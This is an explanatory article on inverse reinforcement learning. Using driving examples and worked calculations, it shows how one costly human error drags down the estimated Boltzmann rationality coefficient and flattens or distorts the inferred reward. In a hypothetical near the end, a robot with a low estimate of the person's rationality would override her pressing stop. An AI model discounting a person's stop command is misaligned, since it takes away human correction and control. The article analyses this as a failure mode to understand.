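# How One Costly Error Distorts Boltzmann Rationality Estimates in Inverse Reinforcement Learning

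## How a learner infers rewards and rationality from choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer what a person wants from what the person does. They search for a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation, that would account for the person's behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning does the reverse, starting from a reward function and searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) posed the problem for optimal behaviour. People make mistakes, so later methods usually add a model of how they err. The most common is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the reward it loses. Its one free parameter, the rationality coefficient β, sets how strongly choices follow value. If a learner also estimates β from the same choices,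 a single mistake that loses a lot of reward can distort the results, because it lowers the one estimate of β that applies to every choice.

Researchers use IRL when they cannot write the reward down. Driving is the usual example. A driver weighs speed against safety, comfort and fuel, and it is hard to specify exactly how those should trade off (Abbeel and Ng, 2004, *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Watching drivers is much easier. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) is a Google Maps project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

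### What a driver's routes reveal

Suppose a driver can get to work through a dangerous crossing or by a longer road around it. On Monday the detour adds 3 minutes, and she takes it. On Tuesday roadworks mean it would add 8 minutes, and she drives through the crossing. If she always does what is best for her and cares only about travel time and avoiding the crossing, then avoiding it is worth between 3 and 8 minutes to her.

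On Wednesday the detour adds only 2 minutes, but she drives through the crossing anyway. Monday's choice implies a value of at least 3 minutes and Wednesday's implies at most 2, so no single value fits both.

This is common in real data. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues studied 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh over 12 weeks and more than 100,000 miles. They noted that earlier methods struggle when no single reward function makes the observed behaviour optimal, either because the driver is imperfect or because the model leaves out something the driver cares about. A learner needs some way to treat either Monday or Wednesday as a mistake and to decide how much each should count.

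### Actions, values and the Boltzmann formula

IRL describes the driver's problem as a Markov decision process. A *state* is the situation she is in, such as the stretch of road she is on. An *action* is a choice she can make there, such as turning left at the next junction. The *reward* R(s) is a number representing how much she values being in state s. It is mostly negative for a driver, who wants to avoid delay and danger. Ziebart and colleagues' map of Pittsburgh had more than 300,000 states (road segments) and 900,000 actions (transitions at intersections).

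A turn that looks good now may lead into a traffic jam, so the immediate reward is the wrong thing to compare. The *action value* Q takes in what comes later:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, V(s′) is the most reward the driver can expect from there on, E is the average over random outcomes, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For the turn towards the crossing, Q is roughly minus the minutes left in the trip, minus her penalty for the crossing.

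The *cost gap* of an option is the Q of the best available option minus the Q of that option. The *regret* of a choice is the cost gap of the option the person chose, so it is zero when she chose the best option.

The Boltzmann model turns values into probabilities:

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

The sum runs over all actions b available in state s. With β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the person always picks the best one. (Symbols differ between papers. Rawat and Rust, for instance, write 1/σ for this coefficient and keep β for the discount factor.)

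With only two options, divide the top and bottom of the formula by the numerator for the worse one. What remains depends on the cost gap d alone:

P(error) = 1 / (1 + exp(βd))

| β | d = 0.1 | d = 1 | d = 5 | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.076 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.0067 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| ln 49 ≈ 3.89 | 0.40 | 0.020 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴ |

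Each extra unit of cost gap multiplies the odds of choosing correctly by e^β, so errors become exponentially rarer as the gap grows. Under this model, someone who errs once in fifty choices when the gap is 1 should practically never err when the gap is 20.

### Where the model came from

The formula is much older than IRL. Psychologists and economists have long used it to model human choice, under names such as the Bradley–Terry model (for pairs) and the multinomial logit. Part of its appeal is that it satisfies an axiom proposed by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, which says that the odds between two options should not depend on what other options are available. Under the Boltzmann formula, the ratio of two options' probabilities is exp(β × the difference in their values), regardless of the other options.

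*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) introduced the formula to IRL as a probability model for an expert's actions, with a coefficient representing the observer's confidence in the expert's ability to choose well. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues arrived at an exponential form by looking for the maximum-entropy distribution over whole routes. This distribution matches the observed drivers' averages for features such as turns and mileage on each type of road, while adding as few other assumptions as possible.

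The two models give the same probabilities for a single choice but can differ over a sequence of choices. If three routes have equal reward and two of them share their first road, the action-by-action model gives the separate route a probability of 50 percent and the others 25 percent each, while the route model gives each a third. On the withheld Pittsburgh trips, the route model's most likely path overlapped with the real one for 78.8 percent of the distance, compared with 77.3 percent for the action model. The difference is modest, and both models penalize lost reward exponentially.

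More than one account could explain why a person would choose this way. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derived the formula for a person who settles for a result that is, on average, within some slack of the best, where more slack means a lower β. Economists tend to assume instead that each option has an extra value that the person can see and the observer cannot, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution. The person then chooses perfectly, and the choices look noisy only to the observer. Under this account, Wednesday's choice was not a mistake; perhaps the driver was late. Both accounts give the same probabilities, so choice data of this kind cannot distinguish between them. But a very costly choice is a large mistake under the first account and a sign of a large hidden reason under the second.

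The model remains the standard assumption. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) call it the most widely used model of human feedback in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, though they also list critics and alternatives. Rawat and Rust (2026) found that economics and machine learning use essentially the same choice formula. New statistical theory still starts from this model, as in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026).

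### Likelihood, and three ways to treat β

The *likelihood* of a candidate reward function is the probability the model assigns to the observed choices if that reward function is the true one. Learners usually treat the choices as independent once the reward is fixed, so the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices.

Suppose the driver has β = 1 and everything is measured in minutes. If the crossing is as bad for her as losing 5 minutes, her three choices have probabilities of 0.88, 0.95 and 0.05, and the likelihood is 0.04. If it is as bad as losing 2.5 minutes, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.996 and 0.38, and the likelihood is 0.14. The best fit is close to 2.5 minutes. Her choices no longer contradict each other, because Monday's and Wednesday's both become mistakes with a regret of half a minute, and mistakes that small are common at β = 1.

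A product of many small probabilities is hard to work with, so learners take its logarithm, which is a sum. In a choice between two options with cost gap d, a correct choice adds −ln(1 + exp(−βd)) to the *log-likelihood* and an error adds −ln(1 + exp(βd)). Both terms are negative, so the best fit is the one whose total is closest to zero.

Now consider a person whose values the learner already knows. She makes 100 routine choices, each between two options with a cost gap of 1, and gets 2 of them wrong. Only β is unknown, and the log-likelihood is

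ℓ(β) = −98 ln(1 + exp(−β)) − 2 ln(1 + exp(β))

This comes to −33.3 at β = 1, −16.7 at β = 2, −9.8 at β = 3.89 and −12.2 at β = 6. A low β predicts far too many errors, and a high β gives too little probability to the two errors that occurred. How the learner uses this curve depends on how its designer treats β.

The simplest option is to fix β in advance, and the usual default is 1. Ramachandran and Amir also held their coefficient fixed. They remarked in a footnote that the probability of the evidence should strictly be conditioned on the coefficient too, but that treating it as a plain parameter is simpler. A fixed β doesn't change in response to an odd observation, but it can be badly wrong. For example, β = 1 predicts about 27 errors in the 100 routine choices, and the person made 2.

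To estimate β by maximum likelihood, the learner picks the value that maximizes the log-likelihood of the observed choices. When every gap is 1, this value makes the predicted error rate, 1/(1 + exp(β)), equal the observed one. An observed error rate of 0.02 gives β = ln 49, or about 3.89. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments by Ghosal and colleagues in which estimating β improved the learned reward.

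**Holding a belief over β.** A Bayesian learner starts with a prior probability for each reward function r and each β, and multiplies it by the likelihood:

P(r, β | choices) ∝ P(choices | r, β) · P(r) · P(β)

A Bayesian learner ends up with a spread of plausible values for β, whereas maximum likelihood gives a single number. Suppose the learner starts by assigning equal probability to β = 1, β = 3 and β = 4. After the 100 routine choices, β = 4 is about 16 billion times as probable as β = 1, which is enough to rule out a careless person. But it is only 2.8 times as probable as β = 3, so 100 choices are too few to distinguish a careful person from a slightly more careful one.

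### Choices reveal only β times the reward

In the 100 routine choices, the learner knew the cost gaps. In IRL, it has to infer them along with the rationality parameter, and more choices of the same kind can't separate the two, because doubling every gap and halving the rationality parameter leaves the predicted choice probabilities unchanged.

If every reward is multiplied by 10, all the action values grow by the same factor, as Ramachandran and Amir note, and so do the cost gaps. Dividing β by 10 then leaves each product βQ unchanged, so every choice has the same probability as before and the likelihood stays the same. The routine choices fit equally well with β = 3.89 and gaps of 1, with β = 1 and gaps of 3.89, or with β = 0.389 and gaps of 10. The learner therefore can't tell from the fit whether she is less rational or the options differ less to her.

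So β can't be interpreted until the scale of the reward is fixed. One way to fix it is to set β to 1 and accept whatever reward units result. Van der Laan and colleagues do this and describe it as standard. Another is to fix one component of the reward, as the driver example did implicitly by giving each minute of delay a reward of −1. A third is to estimate β from the person's choices in a task where the rewards are already known, then use that estimate in the new task. Kaufmann and colleagues stress that β is not identifiable without a calibration reward of this sort.

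Setting β to 1 still leaves the question of how rational the person is, if the size of the rewards is free to adjust. The learner will infer small reward differences for an unreliable person, and anything that would have lowered the estimate of β will shrink the rewards instead.

Rescaling the rewards still preserves their relative values. If the crossing is worth 2.5 minutes to the driver, it is worth 2.5 minutes at every scale, because rescaling multiplies both values by the same factor. Choices also leave a separate ambiguity because, as Rawat and Rust point out, they depend only on differences between action values. Adding the same constant to every option in a state therefore leaves the choices unchanged. This ambiguity is harmless here because cost gaps and regrets are already differences.

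### Costly errors and dominated actions

A *costly error* is a wrong choice whose cost gap is many times that of the person's routine choices. It differs from choosing a *dominated action*, which is worse than some available alternative in every respect the person cares about. A choice can be both, or either one alone.

Suppose the driver takes a side street that is a few seconds slower than the main road and very slightly more dangerous, for a total cost gap of 0.1. The side street is dominated because it is worse in both respects. Yet at β = 3.89 the model gives this choice a probability of 0.40, so the learner can infer very little from it. On another day she takes an icy mountain road that saves her 10 minutes but exposes her to a danger she would accept a 30-minute delay to avoid. The mountain road is not dominated, because it is faster, but its cost gap is 20, and the model gives the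 choice a probability of 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴.

Many people would call the side street the more obvious mistake, since no trade-off could excuse it. But the Boltzmann formula depends only on the size of the gap, so a dominated action with a gap of 20 would get exactly the same probability as the mountain road.

Dominance starts to matter when the learner must also infer how much the driver minds delay and danger. It can then explain her choice of the mountain road by lowering its estimate of how much she minds danger. But as long as she minds both delay and danger, no weighting of the two makes the side street the better choice, so the learner can explain that choice only as noise or by lowering its estimates for both.

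## Why one costly error lowers the rationality estimate

Suppose the person who got 2 of 100 routine choices wrong now makes one more choice, with a cost gap of 20, like the driver's choice on the icy mountain road. She gets it wrong. The learner is given every cost gap, so it still has only β to estimate. The estimate from the routine choices alone was ln 49, or 3.89. The extra choice lowers it to 1.27, and the fitted model then predicts that she gets 22 percent of her routine choices wrong, when she actually got 2 percent wrong.

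### Expected regret must equal observed regret

One formula covers the log-likelihood of both a correct choice and an error:

ln P(choice) = −β × regret − ln(1 + exp(−βd))

A correct choice has a regret of 0, which leaves only the second term. An error has a regret of d, and the two terms add up to −ln(1 + exp(βd)), the same term as before. Adding up all the choices gives

ℓ(β) = −βR − Σ ln(1 + exp(−βdᵢ))

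where R is the total regret of everything she did. The slope of this curve is

ℓ′(β) = Σ dᵢ / (1 + exp(βdᵢ)) − R

Under the Boltzmann model, 1/(1 + exp(βd)) is the probability of an error at gap d. Each term of the sum is therefore a gap multiplied by the probability of an error at that gap, and the whole sum is the total regret the model predicts at that β. The slope of the likelihood curve is zero at its maximum, so total expected regret equals total observed regret at the best-fitting β.

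The same holds with more than two options per choice. Bierlaire's *Maximum likelihood estimation*, a short teaching note on choice models, derives the general rule for the multinomial logit that, at the best fit, each attribute's total over the chosen options equals the total expected under the model. Here the only attribute is the option's value, and β is its coefficient. With two options, the second derivative of ℓ is −Σ dᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the error probability. It is always negative, so ℓ has a single peak and no other β fits the data better.

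This condition depends only on total regret, so one error of cost 20 adds as much to R as twenty errors of cost 1. Someone who never faced a costly choice but got 22 of the 100 routine choices wrong would have the same R = 22 as our person, and for any β above 1 their log-likelihoods would agree to within a hundred-millionth. A learner that estimates β from this likelihood can barely distinguish the two people, even though our person is careful and the other is wrong more than a fifth of the time.

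One might expect the costly choice to account for its own regret and leave the routine choices alone. It can't, because the model gives such an error almost no probability unless β is close to zero. At β = 3.89 the expected regret of the costly choice is 20 × 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴. For that choice to have even one unit of expected regret, β would have to be as low as 0.15. At any moderate β, only the routine choices can supply the missing 20 units. So β falls until 100 choices with a gap of 1 have an expected regret of 22:

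100 / (1 + exp(β)) = 22, which gives β = ln(78/22) ≈ 1.27

The appendix of Jeon and colleagues shows the same relation in another form, in which β and the average error ε that their satisficing person accepts determine each other. As ε rises, β falls, reaching zero when ε equals what a random chooser would lose on average. Beyond that point β is negative, which describes a person who tends to pick the worse option. If someone faces the same choice repeatedly, the maximum likelihood estimate of β solves their equation with the average observed regret in place of ε.

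In the running example, the average regret per choice rises from 0.02 to 22/101, or about 0.22. Jeon and colleagues would read this as the person tolerating about eleven times as much loss as before. But satisficing is a standing habit of accepting results that are good enough, and a person who takes an icy road once in a hundred decisions may have no such habit. Average regret can't distinguish a habit of accepting small losses from one costly error.

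### What the fit gains and loses

The log-likelihoods show why the lower estimate wins.

| | β = 3.89 | β = 1.27 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 routine choices | −9.8 | −27.4 | −69.3 |
| One error at gap 20 | −77.8 | −25.3 | −0.7 |
| Total | −87.6 | −52.7 | −70.0 |
| Predicted routine errors | 2 | 22 | 50 |

Lowering β from 3.89 to 1.27 reduces the log-likelihood of the routine choices by 17.6 but raises that of the costly error by 52.5, making the data as a whole about 10¹⁵ times as probable. This results from the model's exponential form. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) proves that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of her true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. For the costly error, that likelihood is at most exp(−20β), so each extra unit of β lowers the log-likelihood by roughly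 20.

In the β = 0 column, the person chooses between the two options at random. Random choice fits the 101 choices better than β = 3.89 does, even though 98 of the 100 routine choices were correct.

The best-fitting estimate describes her behavior poorly at both small and large gaps. It predicts eleven times as many routine errors as she makes, yet gives the costly error a probability of only about 1 in 100 billion. No value of β would do much better, because β alone sets both the error rate at gap 1 and how quickly errors become rarer as the gap grows. Fitting her data would require a high β at small gaps and a very low one at the large gap.

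A Bayesian learner does no better if its prior includes a low β. For the learner that considered only β = 1, β = 3 and β = 4, the routine choices had made β = 4 about 16 billion times as probable as β = 1. The costly error multiplies the odds in favor of β = 1 by exp(60), making it about 7 × 10¹⁵ times as probable as β = 4 and 41 million times as probable as β = 3. This one observation moves the learner from near certainty that she is careful to near certainty that she is careless.

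This applies only when the learner estimates β. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian IRL methods still have the designer specify β. When β is fixed, the same 20-fold penalty remains in the likelihood but affects only the inferred reward.

### More data and larger gaps

Suppose she faces 99 further choices with a gap of 20 and gets every one right. Now she has erred once in 100 choices with that gap and twice in 100 routine ones, so she is, if anything, more reliable when more is at stake. The estimate stays at 1.27 because at that β the model already predicts a correct choice at gap 20 with near certainty, and the 99 successes together add only about 2 × 10⁻⁸ to the expected regret.

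A single error with a large gap pulls the estimate down much more than any single correct choice can pull it up. At a given β, a correct choice with gap d raises the slope ℓ′ by d/(1 + exp(βd)). This amount is small when the gap is either tiny or large, and it peaks at about 0.28/β. At β = 3.89, a single correct choice can therefore raise the slope by at most about 0.07. A single error at gap 20 lowers it by 20, and an error at gap 200 would lower it by 200.

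The estimate improves slowly as the learner observes more routine choices. With N routine choices at the same 2 percent error rate, the fitted model predicts a routine error rate of 0.02 + 20/N. For 1,000 choices that is 4 percent, twice the true rate, and β is only 3.18. For 10,000 choices it is 2.2 percent and β is 3.79. This recovery depends on her making the costly error only once. If she makes one for every 100 routine choices, the total regret grows in proportion to the data, and the estimate stays at 1.27 however much data the learner has.

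The size of the gap matters most. In the next table, the 100 routine choices stay the same and only the gap of the additional error changes.

| Gap of the additional error | Estimated β | Predicted routine error rate |
|---|---|---|
| no such error | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1 | 3.49 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.59 | 7% |
| 10 | 1.99 | 12% |
| 20 | 1.27 | 22% |
| 40 | 0.32 | 42% |
| 50 | 0.05 | 49% |
| 96 | 0 | 50% |

Over most of this range, each one-unit increase in the gap raises the predicted routine error rate by one percentage point. This stops near a gap of 50, because even a random chooser loses only 50 units on the routine choices. Beyond that point, β is so low that the costly choice also adds to the expected regret. At a gap of 96, the observed regret is 98. A random chooser would also expect to lose 98, half of everything at stake ((100 + 96)/2), so the estimate is exactly zero. For larger gaps, the unrestricted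 estimate falls slightly below zero, and a learner that only allows β ≥ 0 returns zero.

Small data sets reach this point sooner. If a person gets 20 routine choices right and then makes one error with a gap of 20, her observed regret is 20, the same as a random chooser's expected regret. Her estimated β is therefore zero, even though 20 of her 21 choices were correct.

Twenty is a realistic number. Ghosal and colleagues calibrated β on known rewards with the same calculation as in the running example, asking for feedback 5 times on each of 4 rewards. Their feedback was often richer than a choice between two options (a demonstration contains many actions), so the arithmetic doesn't carry over exactly. They describe the procedure as deliberately simple, because they wanted to find out how much a good estimate of β matters. They tested it on several kinds of systematic bias, but did not simulate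 a rare, very costly error among otherwise good choices.

### A breakdown theorem for logistic regression

Statisticians know this collapse from logistic regression, the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from explanatory variables. A logistic regression puts the probability of "yes" at 1/(1 + exp(−u)), where u is an intercept plus each variable times its slope. The Boltzmann model with two options and known cost gaps is a logistic regression without an intercept. The outcome is whether the person picked the better option, the only variable is the cost gap, and the slope is β.

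In *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator*, Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) studied how many outliers must be added to a data set to make the fitted slopes in logistic regression useless. They proved that no fixed number of added outliers, however extreme, can make the estimates arbitrarily large. Earlier work had claimed that extreme outliers could do this, as a single outlier can in ordinary linear regression.

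Their second theorem shows that adding 2(p − 1) well-placed outliers to a sample of any size can bring all the slopes as close to zero as one likes, where p counts the slopes and the intercept together. With three parameters, four added points are enough whether the sample has 40 observations or 40 million, though the points have to lie farther out in a larger sample. Chi and Scott (2011), in *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion*, say that the estimates implode, whereas outliers elsewhere make estimates explode. They give the number of outliers as 2p because their p counts only the explanatory variables.

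The proof compares the fitted model with coin tossing. If all slopes and the intercept are zero, every observation has probability ½, and the log-likelihood of m observations is −m ln 2. The maximum-likelihood fit must do at least as well. Croux and colleagues place pairs of outliers very far out along each axis, with one "yes" and one "no" at the same point. Unless the slopes are tiny, at least one observation then becomes so improbable that its log-probability alone is below −m ln 2, which makes the fit worse than coin tossing.

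With 101 choices, coin tossing (β = 0) has a log-likelihood of −101 ln 2, or about −70. The costly error, with its gap of 20, contributes less than −20β by itself. Any β above about 3.5 therefore fits the data worse than coin tossing, no matter how good the routine choices were. If the gap were 1,000, the same comparison would rule out any β above about 0.07.

It also shows why a single error is enough here, although the theorem requires two outliers per slope. In a general logistic regression, one extreme "yes" rules out slopes that point one way, but slopes that point the other way predict it correctly. Pairing it with a "no" rules those out too. A slope at right angles to the outlier is unaffected by it, so each axis needs its own pair. The Boltzmann model has only one coefficient, β, and the cost gap determines which choice is correct, so the only way to make an error more probable is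 to lower β. The estimate cannot become clearly negative, because such a β would make the 98 correct routine choices improbable.

Croux and colleagues also added a single outlier to real data, a set of 39 observations published by Finney in 1947. Each observation records whether the blood vessels in the skin of a person's fingers constricted after a breath. The explanatory variables are the logarithms of the volume of air and the rate of breathing in, and their fitted slopes are 5.220 and 4.631. In the added observation, constriction occurred, and they varied its two explanatory variables while keeping them equal.

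When the added observation had high values for both variables, the slopes hardly changed, because the model already predicted constriction there, just as the Boltzmann model already predicted the 99 correct costly choices. As the observation moved far towards low values, where the model confidently predicted no constriction, both slopes went towards zero. The model's accuracy fell close to 50 percent, the rate expected from guessing. A single outlier had this effect, although the theorem guarantees it only for four.

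Statisticians call a data point a bad leverage point when it lies far out in the explanatory variables and its outcome contradicts the model. A costly error fits this definition because the gap in value between the options is far larger than in the other choices, and the person picked the wrong option.

Their simulation shows a partial collapse under milder conditions. They generated 1,000 samples of 100 observations, with both true slopes set to 0.1414, and added 11 bad leverage points to each sample. The explanatory variables had ten times the variance at these points as in the rest of the sample, or about three times the spread. The average slope estimates fell to about 0.023 and 0.025, a loss of more than four-fifths. A weighted version of the estimator, which ignores far-out points, stayed close to the true values.

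The theorems exclude data that a line can separate perfectly into "yes" and "no", because the estimate is already infinite. In the Boltzmann case, such data come from a person who never errs. If all 100 routine choices are correct, the best-fitting β is infinite, and one error at gap 20 lowers it to ln 4, or about 1.39. The two routine errors in the running example hardly affect the estimate after the costly error.

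### Why the standard errors give no warning

A researcher who sees β = 1.27 might look at its standard error to judge how far to trust it. For the Boltzmann model the usual formula is

SE = 1 / √(Σ dᵢ² pᵢ(1 − pᵢ))

After the costly error, the standard error falls from 0.71 to 0.24, so the estimate looks three times as precise even though it has moved far from the truth. Its 95 percent confidence interval now runs from about 0.8 to 1.7, and the earlier estimate of 3.89 is almost 11 standard errors above the new one.

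The formula uses the error rates that the fitted model predicts, not the errors the person made. A choice is most informative about β when the predicted error rate is near 50 percent. The costly error raises the predicted error rate on routine choices from 2 to 22 percent, which makes every routine choice appear more informative than it was. The costly choice adds almost nothing to the sum, because the fitted model gives an error there a probability near zero. The effect is stronger with a gap of 96, where the estimate is 0 and the standard error is 0.02.

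Croux and colleagues point out that standard errors explode when the estimate explodes but not when it goes to zero, and conclude that the second kind of breakdown is harder to detect. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, found the same in simulations. In samples of 100, she replaced some values of one explanatory variable with 10, where ordinary values had a standard deviation of 1. With only 1 percent replaced, the standard errors of the maximum likelihood fit were systematically too small, so tests using them declared effects significant far more often than their nominal 5 percent.

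Other checks catch the problem. A *sandwich* standard error replaces the predicted variability with the squared deviations in the data. In the running example it is 1.17, nearly five times the usual standard error, and almost all of it comes from the single costly error. A simpler check is to compare predicted with observed errors. The fitted model predicts 22 errors in the 100 routine choices, and the probability of seeing 2 or fewer under that model is about 7 in a billion. But a learner has to run such a check separately, and neither the estimate nor its reported precision indicates that one is needed.

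### When one choice affects the next

The 101 choices so far were separate decisions, but on a drive to work, each turn determines which turns come later. A learner can score such a sequence by multiplying the Boltzmann probabilities of the individual actions. Alternatively, it can treat the whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, as a single choice with probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). Jeon and colleagues use whole trajectories in their main formula and mention the action version as a variant. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses the action version and calculates each action's value assuming perfect choices from then on.

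The two methods give the same estimate if no choice changes the options or rewards of later choices. The total reward of a trajectory is then a constant minus the sum of the regrets, so its exponential is a constant times a product with one factor per choice. The normalizing sum over all possible trajectories factors in the same way. A day of 101 independent choices gives β = 1.27 under either method.

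The two scoring methods give different estimates when an error ends the episode. Suppose a courier makes the 100 routine choices on her round, 2 of them wrong, and then makes an error that ends the round with another 100 routine choices, each with a gap of 1, still to come. The last error again has a gap of 20, measured against finishing the round perfectly. Scoring single actions still gives 1.27, because it uses only the choices she made. Scoring whole trajectories compares her round with complete rounds of 200 routine choices. Her total regret is 22, the same as for 22 errors in 200 choices, so β is ln(89/11), or 2.09.

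With 1,000 routine choices still to come, the rationality estimate is 3.89, the same as before the costly error. A person with a 2 percent error rate would lose 20 units over 1,000 routine choices, and the courier lost the same amount by never reaching them. In effect, trajectory scoring counts the choices she skipped as if she had made them all correctly.

The two methods give very different estimates when the error comes at the very start. Suppose the courier's first choice costs 20 and ends a round that would have had 100 routine choices. The action method has one observation, an error, and estimates β as zero, while the trajectory method estimates it as 1.39. The estimates differ because β = 0 means something different in each method. For single actions, it means a coin toss at every choice, so half of all rounds would end at the first step. For trajectories, it means that every possible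 round is equally likely. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to go through the remaining 100 choices and only one way to stop at once, so a courier who picks rounds at random would almost never stop at the first step. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) makes the general point that changing β shifts behaviour between random and perfect differently for trajectories than for actions.

A learner can multiply action probabilities and still reach the trajectory method's answer. *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior* (2019) shows that a model in which travellers choose one road at a time can give the same probabilities as one in which they choose among complete paths, provided that the value of each action includes a bonus for the number and quality of the continuations it leaves open. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives the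 recursion, in which the value of a state is the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q) over the available actions, instead of the usual largest Q. A learner that uses these "soft" values instead of ordinary optimal values would judge the courier as the trajectory method does.

It is debatable whether soft or ordinary optimal values suit people better. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defends soft values on the grounds that a person with limited abilities is less likely to use a strategy that is highly sensitive to mistakes. She may prefer a slower road with room for error to a faster one where any slip is serious. Under ordinary optimal values, each such choice counts as regret and slightly lowers the estimated β, though under soft values it can count as sensible.

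Randomness creates another problem when a learner scores whole trajectories. Suppose the icy road carries a 1 percent chance of a crash that would be as bad for the driver as losing 3,000 minutes. The road saves 10 minutes but has an expected crash loss of 30, so taking it is 20 minutes worse on average than the alternative. If she arrives safely, her trip was 10 minutes faster than the alternative and shows no regret. If she crashes, its regret is 2,990 minutes. A learner that scores the trip by its outcome would therefore rate the same decision as either excellent or catastrophic. Ghosal and colleagues score demonstrations action by action for a related reason. When outcomes are random, a person can't choose a trajectory in advance and can only react to what happens.

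Both methods also treat each error as independent of the others. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues that Boltzmann models model people poorly because they miss systematic dependencies between a person's actions over time. If the driver wrongly believes that the council grits the mountain road, she will take it every icy morning. This one false belief adds regret to the total each time she acts on it. A second such morning would lower her estimated β from 1.27 to 0.33.

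## What happens to the inferred reward

A learner uses its estimate of β to interpret other choices. Suppose it estimates β from the 101 choices with known cost gaps, then observes the same person in a setting where her reward is unknown. The lower the estimate of β, the less each of her choices there changes the inferred reward.

### How much a single choice reveals

Suppose she can drive home by a quiet road or a noisy one, and both take the same time. The learner considers two hypotheses: the quiet road is better for her by 1 unit, or the noisy road is. She takes the quiet road. That choice is exp(β) times as probable if she prefers quiet as if she prefers noise.

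A learner that started with even odds now has odds of 49 to 1 in favor of quiet if β is 3.89, but only about 3.5 to 1 if β is 1.27. It needs 2 choices consistent with quiet to reach 1,000 to 1 with the higher estimate, and 6 with the lower one. Errors that lose more reward slow the learner down much more.

| Gap of the costly error | Estimated β | Odds from one choice | Consistent choices needed for 1,000 to 1 |
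|---|---|---|---|
| no such error | 3.89 | 49 to 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1.27 | 3.5 to 1 | 6 |
| 40 | 0.32 | 1.4 to 1 | 22 |
| 96 | 0 | 1 to 1 | never |

Opposite choices cancel out, so if she takes the quiet road n more times than the noisy one, the odds that she prefers the quiet road are exp(βn). Lowering β, as long as it stays above zero, doesn't change which hypothesis is more likely, but it makes the learner less sure of it.

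The mean of the learner's belief also moves towards zero. After the learner observes one choice of the quiet road, that road's expected advantage is 0.96 units at β = 3.89 and 0.56 at β = 1.27. This flattened reward still ranks the options correctly, but the difference between them is smaller.

### What a robot does with a flattened reward

A robot that simply picks the option with the highest expected reward would take the quiet road in both cases. Its behaviour changes when it weighs the inferred reward against something that has not shrunk, such as a prior belief, the penalty for asking a question or the harm from acting on a wrong guess.

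Suppose an assistant can reroute her whole commute onto quiet roads. The change gains 1 unit if she likes quiet and loses 20 if she doesn't, so the assistant should act only when the odds that she likes quiet are better than 20 to 1. With β = 3.89, it can act after seeing one choice. With β = 1.27, it has to see three, and until then it should ask her or leave the commute as it is.

Waiting for two more choices does little damage, but a low β also makes the robot give less weight to her corrections. Ghosal and colleagues model a person stopping a robot as a Boltzmann choice of when to stop. Suppose a robot puts the odds at 10 to 1 that carrying on is better for her by 1 unit rather than worse by 1 unit, and she then presses stop. At β = 3.89, the odds become about 5 to 1 that stopping is better. At β = 1.27, the estimate that results from her one mistake on an icy road, they are still 2.8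 to 1 in favour of carrying on. If the robot acted on its own estimate, it would override her.

The estimate of β also affects which kind of feedback the learner requests. Ghosal and colleagues calculated how much a learner can expect to learn from demonstrations, in which a person performs the whole task, and from comparisons, in which she picks the better of two trajectories. With the same β for both kinds of feedback, demonstrations were more informative when the person was highly rational, and comparisons were more informative when she was not. A noisy person who can do anything will often do something uninformative, whereas a comparison can limit her to two options that differ in a useful way. A learner whose estimate of β is too low may therefore request comparisons when a demonstration would have been more informative.

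### If β is fixed, the error rewrites the reward

So far the learner has explained the costly error by lowering β. If the designer has fixed β, the learner can only change the reward.

The icy mountain road saved the driver 10 minutes, but she would accept a 30-minute delay to avoid its danger. Suppose the learner knows how much she values time but not how much she minds the danger. If the danger is as bad as 30 minutes of delay, the icy road is 20 minutes worse than the other road, and the probability that she chooses it is 1.6 × 10⁻³⁴ at β = 3.89. If the danger is only as bad as 10 minutes of delay, the two roads are equally good and the probability is one half.

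The natural logarithm of the ratio between these probabilities is about 77, or 77 *nats* of evidence. Each nat multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, so together they multiply the odds that she hardly minds the danger by about 3 × 10³³. If the learner had started with odds of a billion to one against this, that would offset only 21 nats. With β set to the usual default of 1, the evidence falls to 19 nats, which still multiplies the odds by 240 million.

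The learner's conclusions about routine choices still hold because β has not changed. But an assistant that relies on this reward would send her over the icy road whenever it saved more than about 10 minutes. A low β would make all of the learner's estimates uncertain, whereas here the learner assigns almost all its probability to a wrong estimate for the danger she most wants to avoid.

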